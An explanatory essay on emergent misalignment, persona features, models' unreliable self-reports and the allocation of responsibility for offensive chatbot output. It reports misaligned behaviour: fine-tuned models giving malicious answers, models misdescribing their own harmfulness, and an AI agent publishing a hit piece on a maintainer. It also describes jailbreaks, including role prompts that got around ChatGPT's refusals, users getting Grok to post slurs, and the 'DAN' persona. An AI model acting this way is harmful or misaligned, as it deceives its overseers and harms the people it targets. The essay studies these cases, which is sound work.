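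OpenAI's researchers then looked for the passages of ordinary text that activate the feature most. Their examples are German airmen laughing about shooting at a crowd during the Second World War, a schemer in a piece of Harry Potter fan fiction, and a man explaining a method for getting any woman into bed. Each is a quotation from someone the surrounding text presents as morally dubious. Several of the other nine features respond to sarcasm or fiction, including one for satirical bad advice and one for scathing reviews.

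Wang and colleagues explain the result in three steps. In pretraining, GPT-4o learned to write as many kinds of characters, some of them malicious. Fine-tuning on wrong answers then strengthened the malicious characters, because they are more likely to give wrong answers. Those characters also have views about dictators and money, so the change spread to other subjects.

A later OpenAI post, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (December 2025), examined the features that had become less active. The feature that had weakened most is normally active at the start of the assistant's replies and on web pages that explain things in a neutral, practical tone. Restoring it brought misalignment below 1 percent in every misaligned version of GPT-4o. Weakening such features in the original model did much less to cause misalignment, which suggests that they suppress the malicious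 character but that losing them doesn't create it.

In 2025, Anthropic studied models' traits using what it called persona vectors. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) explains the method. Researchers prompt a model to show a trait, then prompt it to suppress the trait, and the difference in its internal activity gives a direction for that trait. They found directions for evil, sycophancy and hallucination (making things up), and could use them to predict and control the personality changes that narrow fine-tuning causes. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a model on a character changes its behaviour coherently and persistently across contexts, while leaving its general abilities intact.

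Nadaf tested whether the malicious character exists in a model before fine-tuning. The Qwen model processed the same response after two different prompts, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other as careful. Because the response was identical, the difference in internal activity reflected who was supposed to be speaking. The differences overlapped across four unrelated subjects 657 times as much as random directions would. When Nadaf removed this shared part during fine-tuning on bad data, misaligned answers fell from 27.7 percent to zero, while removing a random part of the same size changed nothing. Adding the shared part to the original model raised misaligned answers to as much as 45.4 percent.

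Those numbers come from only one model. Removing the shared part also prevented the model from learning the narrow task, so it may have blocked learning from the bad data in general, not just the data's effect on other subjects.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, traced such features in open models to their likely sources. They steered four models with individual features, which raised the rate of misaligned answers to as much as 62 percent. Then they searched a million web documents for text related to those features and kept finding stories about villains, domination and characters who set out to do harm.

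*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) tracked the direction for evil as a model learned to predict text, and found that it changed mostly early on. The researchers sorted the resulting text by four motives that the psychologist Roy Baumeister distinguished: harm as a means to an end, harm for pleasure, harm for the sake of an ideal, and attacks on people who have wounded the attacker's pride. Wounded pride and idealism were both rare. Yet much human bigotry draws on one or the other, as when someone feels that immigrants look down on him or thinks he is defending his nation. On this evidence, the model's idea of evil is closer to a film villain than to an ordinary person with a grievance.

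### A character or an attitude of the model's own

A critic could accept all these experiments and still deny that any of the models had an attitude. On that reading, the network has learned what villains are like, and fine-tuning made it write as one. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) applies the same idea to ordinary chatbots. It describes the assistant as roughly like a character in a story that the network generates. In this account, the network learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and post-training selects and refines one of them.

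An opponent could reply that the network itself became malicious. Both sides would expect a model trained on wrong advice about cars to start talking about robbing banks, and a feature for malice to control that talk. The fraction in the rule is close to 1, so we can't use the main results to decide between them.

Some details better fit the idea that the model is playing a character it has learned. Wang and colleagues also trained o3-mini, which writes out its reasoning, by rewarding it for wrong answers. The original o3-mini often mentioned in its reasoning that it was answering as ChatGPT. The retrained versions sometimes named a different role, such as a "bad boy" persona or "DAN" ("Do Anything Now"), a character users had invented to get around ChatGPT's rules. This looks like a switch of roles, but it isn't conclusive, because a person who had really become cynical might also describe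 himself with a ready-made label.

The malice also has no particular target. A person who despises gay people may be kind to everyone else, but the fine-tuned models picked up homophobia, admiration for dictators and enthusiasm for fraud all at once, from examples that mentioned none of these subjects. We would expect this mix from a stock villain, who holds whatever views villains in the training text tend to hold.

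The misalignment was also easy to undo. Wang and colleagues took a model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it on 120 examples of secure code, after which almost none of its answers were misaligned. Training on correct health advice worked nearly as well. This is evidence against intent, though weaker than it seems. A person who despised his neighbours would not usually stop because someone corrected his code, but we know little about how quickly a machine's attitudes would change if it had any.

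Someone who thinks attitudes are stable dispositions may find the distinction artificial. They could call a fine-tuned model malicious if it always gave malicious answers on every subject, no matter where it learned to do so. The experiments don't fully meet that standard either. Wang and colleagues graded answers to separate prompts, so a model could score as misaligned for suggesting a bank robbery without having to keep pursuing a harmful aim after meeting an obstacle.

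All of these models also had special training or steering. Nobody had fine-tuned GPT-3 on bad advice before it wrote its essay on Ethiopia, so these results don't show that a toxic persona produced the essay. Researchers could check this in a current model by measuring whether the toxic persona feature is active when the model produces a racist sentence. If it isn't, the sentence probably comes from a narrower association, like the one between a dialect and the word "lazy". The method might detect even slight changes. In GPT-4o, the feature became more active when only 5 percent of the training examples were bad, although behavioural tests still showed no misalignment.

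### What models report about themselves

Emergent misalignment gives researchers an unusual chance to check models' self-reports, because they know how they fine-tuned each model and can measure how it behaves. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned six copies of a Qwen model, each on a different kind of bad data. They asked each copy 350 questions, ten times each, about stereotypes, discrimination, dangerous advice and other sensitive subjects. They also showed each copy descriptions of a well-behaved and a badly behaved AI system and asked which one it resembled.

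| Training data | Questions with a harmful answer in ten tries | Chose the badly behaved system |
|---|---|---|
| Risky financial, extreme sports or bad medical advice | 87–93% | 96–100% |
| Insecure code | 65% | 0% |
| Bad security advice | 97% | 0% |
| Bad legal advice | 92% | 0% |

The copy with the most harmful record was one of those that always identified with the well-behaved system, so we would have judged it harmless if we had relied on its self-report.

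The copies in the lower three rows also tended to reject their worst answers when asked which of two answers they would be more likely to give. When researchers showed the insecure-code copy its own answer beside an invented alternative, it picked its own 97 percent of the time if the answer was harmless and 14 percent if it was very harmful. Guessing would have given 50 percent. An early analysis of the models' internal activity offers a simpler explanation than the denial or deceit we might suspect in a person. It found that harmful behaviour and self-assessment lay along nearly unrelated directions, so fine-tuning could change one without changing the other much.

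Even the accurate reports may not come from self-knowledge. Weckauff and colleagues point out that a model writing as a malicious assistant will describe itself as malicious because such a character would say so. The report would then be accurate only because the same character also gave the harmful answers.

In another experiment, the researchers first trained copies of the model on 600 examples in which the assistant claims to be conscious and to have feelings, then on bad advice. These copies rated themselves as more misaligned than copies trained on the bad advice alone, but gave harmful answers about as often. So a developer can change what a model reports about its character with little effect on how it behaves. A model's statement that it hates Ethiopians is therefore little more than a reason to test how it treats them.

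### Whose intent the network represents

Internal evidence has a similar problem, because a network can represent an intention that belongs to the user. *They Infer What You Meant* (Kwon, 2026) shows this with messages in which people share something they have made, some wanting recognition and others wanting criticism. In one pair, the first person is proud of the work and the second asks for blunt comments, but both messages end with the same words: "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now."

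Kwon trained a probe, a simple statistical test, to tell from a model's internal activity which of the two the sender wanted. On new phrasings, the probe was right every time in each of six models from four families, while a test that only counted words did no better than chance. The probe worked almost as well on two models without post-training, so they had learned to represent the sender's intent from predicting text. It also worked when the sender only implied a preference, such as by mentioning that the birdhouse was a present for his mother or was going into his portfolio. The probe was right in 87 to 95 percent of these cases, though counting words was right in 65 percent.

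The models did not always act on what they represented. One small Qwen model gave senders the simple recognition they wanted only 65 percent of the time, and otherwise offered unrequested feedback. When Kwon steered it along a direction closely related to the sender's intent, the rate rose to 98 percent. Three of the six models showed such a gap between representation and behavior.

Kwon's result would pass a careless version of the test for a matching internal state. Kwon found a state that represents an intent, and altering related activity changed the output, but the sender, not the model, wanted recognition for a birdhouse. The same mistake is easy to make with offensive text. When a user tries to get a chatbot to insult his colleague, a probe may detect an intent to insult, and the reply may become harsher when researchers strengthen that representation, but the intent could be the user's.

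Kwon's steering experiments also show that such a representation can be far from a wish to help. In two Qwen models, the steering strength that made them respect requests for recognition also made them withhold criticism from most of the people who had asked for it.

To test whether a model has an intent of its own, researchers would have to use a friendly user and a harmless request. If a probe still detected an aim to hurt that user, and weakening that aim made the replies kinder, the aim could not be the user's. It might still belong to a character the model had learned to write, so the researchers would then have to change the persona and measure the aim again.

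## The intentions of the people behind an offensive output

A language model's offensive output can be evidence of human intent even if the model has none, because people wrote the text it learned from, trained it, put it in a product and gave it a prompt. Scrabble tiles on the floor may spell a slur without anyone having meant anything by it. If someone has glued the same tiles to a board and hung it in the hallway, we can be fairly sure that a person meant something, though the tiles still have no intent.

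Four groups of people are involved. The people who wrote the training text supplied the words. Some of them wrote racist sentences and meant them, but they were insulting their own readers, and most had never heard of a language model. The developer chooses the training text and decides which behaviour to reward. The deployer offers the model to the public, usually with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives along with the user's words. The user writes the request. With Philosopher AI, OpenAI was the developer and Ayfer the deployer. One company can be both, as xAI is with Grok, the chatbot that replies to people on the social network X.

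*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) divides responsibility among investors, developers, deployers and users according to how specific each party's prior intent was. Someone who asks for a particular slur intended that output. A developer that rewards lively answers intended nothing so specific, but it was reckless if it knowingly took a serious risk without good reason, and negligent if it overlooked a risk that a careful developer would have noticed.

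### Changing the prompt and the instructions

To find out whose choices an output reflects, we can ask what the model would have written in reply to an ordinary prompt, and what it would have written if nobody had changed its instructions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot gives hateful replies at these rates:

| Instructions | Ordinary prompt | Provocative prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.1% | 2% |
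| Changed | 4% | 40% |

The provocation alone adds 1.9 percentage points and the new instructions alone add 3.9, but together they add 39.9. The deployer can truthfully say that few of the hateful replies would have appeared without the provocation, and the users can say the same about the instructions. One way to divide the increase is to average what each change adds alone and what it adds after the other has been made. The provocation then accounts for (1.9 + 36) / 2, or about 19 points, and the instructions for (3.9 + 38) / 2, or about 21.

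According to *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, the traditional legal test is how much a decision raised the risk of a foreseeable kind of harm, and a rule divides responsibility into shares. These shares measure influence, not intent. An engineer who pastes in the wrong file could have a larger share than a bigot who writes the prompt. To judge intent, we have to ask whether wanting the offensive output would have made a person's choice more likely.

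### Users who wanted offensive text

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot meant to sound like a good-natured young American woman, on Twitter in March 2016. Within hours it was repeating users' racist remarks and then producing its own, according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. Microsoft blamed "a coordinated effort by some users" and suspended the account, which had by then posted more than 96,000 times.

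When Tay repeated a user's words, the post would not have existed without them. Those posts are evidence of what the user wanted, but almost no evidence about Tay. The posts that Tay composed are harder to attribute. The campaign probably influenced them, but nobody chose the sentences, and measuring the campaign's contribution would require a copy of Tay that had never encountered those users.

In the New Statesman article *ChatGPT proves that AI still has a racism problem*, Vock (2022) asked ChatGPT for a racist story, and it declined. He then got racist text by giving it a role, sometimes without asking for hostility. When he told it to play a contributor to a racist magazine and write about Barack Obama, it produced six paragraphs, including the claim that African Americans are inferior to white people. It also wrote a Nazi's defence of the Nuremberg Laws.

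Since the plain request failed, the article on Obama is strong evidence that the person who wrote the prompt wanted racist text. That isn't evidence that the person was racist, because a journalist testing a filter could have typed the same words as a bigot looking for material.

But Vock supplied only the role, and the accusation that Obama played the "race card" came from other people's writing. Kanta Dihal, an AI researcher at Cambridge, told Vock that filtering racist texts out of the training data was possible in theory but would make training vastly more expensive. OpenAI's choice of training text is therefore better evidence of the risks it would accept than of what it wanted ChatGPT to write.

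In another test, Vock asked for computer code that would use a person's race and gender to judge whether they would be a good scientist, and the code selected only white men. He had chosen the criteria but hadn't specified which groups to select, so more of this result came from the training text and less from him.

In March 2025, about a week after X began letting users summon Grok to reply in public, some of them found ways to make it post the N-word. Futurism reported that they asked indirectly, getting Grok to spell out the slur while explaining something else or converting text in which they had hidden it. In the conversion cases, the user had in effect written the slur, and Grok only made it readable. One reply printed the word and, a few words later, said that Grok would not "use or endorse" it.

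An ordinary question would probably not have produced most of these posts, so they are mainly evidence of the users' intentions. They also become evidence about xAI's intentions the longer they continue. The first slur may have surprised the company, but Futurism reported that users had been prompting such posts for weeks.

### Instructions that someone wrote

In May 2025, a user asked Grok about a baseball pitcher's pay and got a reply about "white genocide" in South Africa. Czopek (2025), writing for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, reports that xAI attributed the reply to an "unauthorized modification" of the system prompt, which directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The question was ordinary, and under the earlier instructions Grok would presumably have answered about baseball. Almost all the evidence therefore points to the intent of the person who edited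 the prompt, which was quite specific.

Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025 are more complicated. Over the 4 July weekend, xAI changed Grok's published instructions, telling it to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) described the change on 8 July in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*. That day, after a troll account called children killed in a Texas flood "future fascists", Grok wrote that people with Jewish surnames kept turning up in anti-white activism. When asked which historical figure could best deal with the problem, it named Adolf Hitler. It also called itself "MechaHitler". Musk said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts".

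xAI gave a different explanation, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length. An update late on 7 July had added some old instructions that xAI no longer used, and they stayed active for 16 hours. xAI's engineers experimented with the instructions and blamed three of them. One said that Grok was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging. According to xAI, these lines led Grok to reinforce hate speech already in a thread when it should have refused to respond.

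The full statement, reproduced by *Groks instructies*, adds that xAI deleted the instructions and then simulated the posts and threads that had triggered the replies, to confirm that it had solved the problem. This test corresponds to the right-hand column of the invented table, where the provocation stays and the instructions change. If xAI is right, the provocation alone was not enough to produce the replies. Engadget reports that in some cases Grok also praised Hitler or referred to the Nazis without prompting. Those cases belong in the left-hand column and make it harder to blame users.

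Only xAI ran these experiments, and it had an interest in finding a cause it could simply delete. It also says it rebuilt the whole system before reporting the problem solved, so the final simulations may have tested more than one change. The programmer Simon Willison noticed that the line about offending people didn't appear in the history of xAI's published prompts, so outsiders couldn't use that history to check when xAI wrote or withdrew the line.

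Still, someone wrote the line, which is evidence that a person at xAI once wanted a chatbot that would risk offending certain people. It is hardly evidence that anyone wanted praise for Hitler. If the line came back by accident, as xAI says, perhaps nobody intended even the milder offence that day. But the published instruction about politically incorrect claims was deliberate, and xAI's account doesn't rule out that it had an effect.

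The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes a more direct test of the influence of such instructions. New York Times reporters asked Grok 41 political questions from a research institute under the different system prompts xAI had used over time. By 11 July, more than half the answers had moved to the right. A business version, which runs without these instructions, gave much more neutral answers to the same questions. This is good evidence that the deployer's instructions changed Grok's politics, though the test measured political leaning, not hatred.

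It is weaker evidence of what xAI wanted from any single answer. According to the Times passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025), about a third of the answers moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion. Musk had complained that Grok was too "woke", so he presumably didn't want that shift. An instruction can show what its writer intended even when the output doesn't match it.

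### An insult that perhaps nobody ordered

In March 2026, users on X began asking Grok for "vulgar" comments. *Grok posts about fatal football disasters 'sickening', says government* (Harris, 2026) reports that Grok abused Islam and Hinduism and falsely blamed Liverpool fans for the Hillsborough disaster, in which 97 of them died. When people objected, Grok called its reply "an AI's prompted, exaggerated response to a user's request for vulgar football banter".

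The request matters because an ordinary question about Liverpool would be much less likely to produce that accusation in those terms. But someone who asks for rude jokes about a rival club hasn't necessarily asked for a lie about how its supporters died. The request is evidence that the user wanted to offend, but the lie also reflects the training text and whatever safeguards xAI had. X's representative told a parliamentary committee that there had been "some unacceptable responses" and that engineers were investigating, according to Vibe 107.6's *Elon Musk's X grilled over appalling and offensive Grok posts on Hillsborough*.

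A month earlier, an AI agent called MJ Rathbun had published an article attacking the programmer Scott Shambaugh, who had rejected code it submitted to a widely used software library. The attack was personal rather than racist, but the case is unusually well documented, and there may have been no hostile prompt. The agent's anonymous operator later claimed not to have ordered the article or read it before it was published. The operator's messages were usually a few words long, such as "you respond, dont ask me".

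The operator also released the agent's personality file, which included the description "scientific programming God" and instructions to have strong opinions and not to "stand down", but also not to be an "asshole". In The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh gives 75 percent odds that the agent acted without direction, 20 percent that the operator ordered or approved the attack and 5 percent that a person was posing as an agent. These are one victim's estimates, but he gives reasons for them, such as that the agent worked for 59 hours without a break and wrote too fast for a person.

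Even the combative lines in the file may not show what the operator intended. The file contained an invitation for the agent to revise it, and the operator claimed not to know when "Don't stand down" was added. Rerunning the agent with the standard personality file and another rejection would show how much the changes mattered, but not who made them. The operator also left the agent running for six days after the attack. That is easier to interpret, and it suggests indifference to the harm, or at least more interest in the experiment than in the person it had hurt.

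### Whether responsibility has a gap

If nobody intended a particular sentence, it may seem that nobody is responsible for it. The philosopher Andreas Matthias made a similar argument about learning machines in *The responsibility gap* (2004). When an ordinary machine does harm, we blame the people who designed or operated it, because they controlled how it worked. A machine that learns may do things they could not predict, so blaming them seems unfair, and we can't blame the machine either if it isn't a moral agent. Matthias concluded that society must either do without such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept a gap in responsibility.

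One reply, reported in *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, is that people who deploy a system they neither understand nor control are responsible because they chose to deploy it. Vallor and Vierkant (2024), in *Find the Gap*, call the lack of knowledge and control a "red herring", since cognitive science shows that people have similar trouble understanding and controlling their own behaviour. We still hold a man responsible for blurting out an insult, even if he can't explain where it came from.

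Negligence law can hold people responsible for harm without a finding that they intended it. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) explains that under English law, a person is negligent if he owes someone a duty of care, breaches it and thereby causes a loss. The duty covers injuries he could reasonably foresee. According to the paper, negligence will settle some cases but not all, because an agent may make hundreds of decisions after a single prompt, and its user can't foresee every one. More harms will become foreseeable as people learn what agents do.

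Whether an offensive output was foreseeable depends on how precisely we describe it. Nobody at xAI could have predicted the exact words about Jewish surnames, but anyone who tells a chatbot to match the tone of posts on X can predict that it will sometimes match hateful ones. Foreseeing that kind of output is enough, just as a dog's owner doesn't have to know which child it will bite. *Stochastic, Dynamic, Fluid Autonomy in Agentic AI* (2025) points out that specific harms are harder to foresee from a general-purpose system than from one with a narrow use. That helps a developer whose model fails in a new way, but public chatbots had been known to produce slurs since Tay, so Microsoft could plead inexperience in 2016 much more plausibly than xAI could in 2025.

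The study materials for *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), which examines how mock jurors assign fault, also separate intention from care. In one scenario, a company's AI system reproduces parts of an unpublished novel that a user had uploaded. The company did not intend this, but it could have asked for explicit consent before training on uploads.

Negligence doesn't explain every offensive output. Suppose a developer tests a model thoroughly, a deployer gives it sensible instructions, a user asks for a recipe, and one reply in ten million contains a slur. Perhaps nobody deserves blame for that reply. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* distinguishes culpability, which concerns blame, from accountability, which concerns tracing and explaining what happened. The company could still owe the reader an explanation and a correction even if it had done nothing wrong.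 For the Grok posts of July 2025, by contrast, we can examine specific choices people made in the instructions.

### Who benefits from blaming the model

Even if Gaumond and Wittes are right that ChatGPT wasn't trying to offend anyone, that doesn't excuse the people who released it, just as a car's lack of intent doesn't excuse a driver who hits a pedestrian. If a model is incapable of intent, there is more reason to examine the conduct of the people involved, because only they could have taken care.

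Blaming the model draws attention away from the people behind its output. After the July posts, Grok was described in a post from its own account as "an unwitting echo for extremist posts", and xAI wrote that certain lines in its instructions had steered it into ignoring its "core values". Both descriptions leave out the person who wrote those lines and the people who released an update without catching them, as does calling Grok a Nazi. Someone who concludes that the chatbot is hateful may demand a better-behaved chatbot and never ask who told it not to be afraid of giving offence.

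Companies can also pass the blame to users. According to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*, the journalist Madhumita Murgia suggested after the Tay affair that Microsoft's strategy would be to call it a well-meaning experiment gone wrong and start a debate about hateful Twitter users. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) notes that providers' terms of service make users responsible for the output, and argues that providers must bear some legal responsibility. A user deserves blame for coaxing out a slur, but not for getting one in reply to an ordinary question about baseball.

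Monti (2026) observes in *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models* that chatbots can't question the guidelines their developers impose, and that users often can't see these guidelines. A person who argues with Grok about an offensive reply is therefore not arguing with whoever wrote its instructions. Willison proposed that xAI update its public record automatically whenever it deploys a new prompt. Outsiders could then rerun an offensive exchange under that day's instructions and again under the previous ones, without relying on the company's account.
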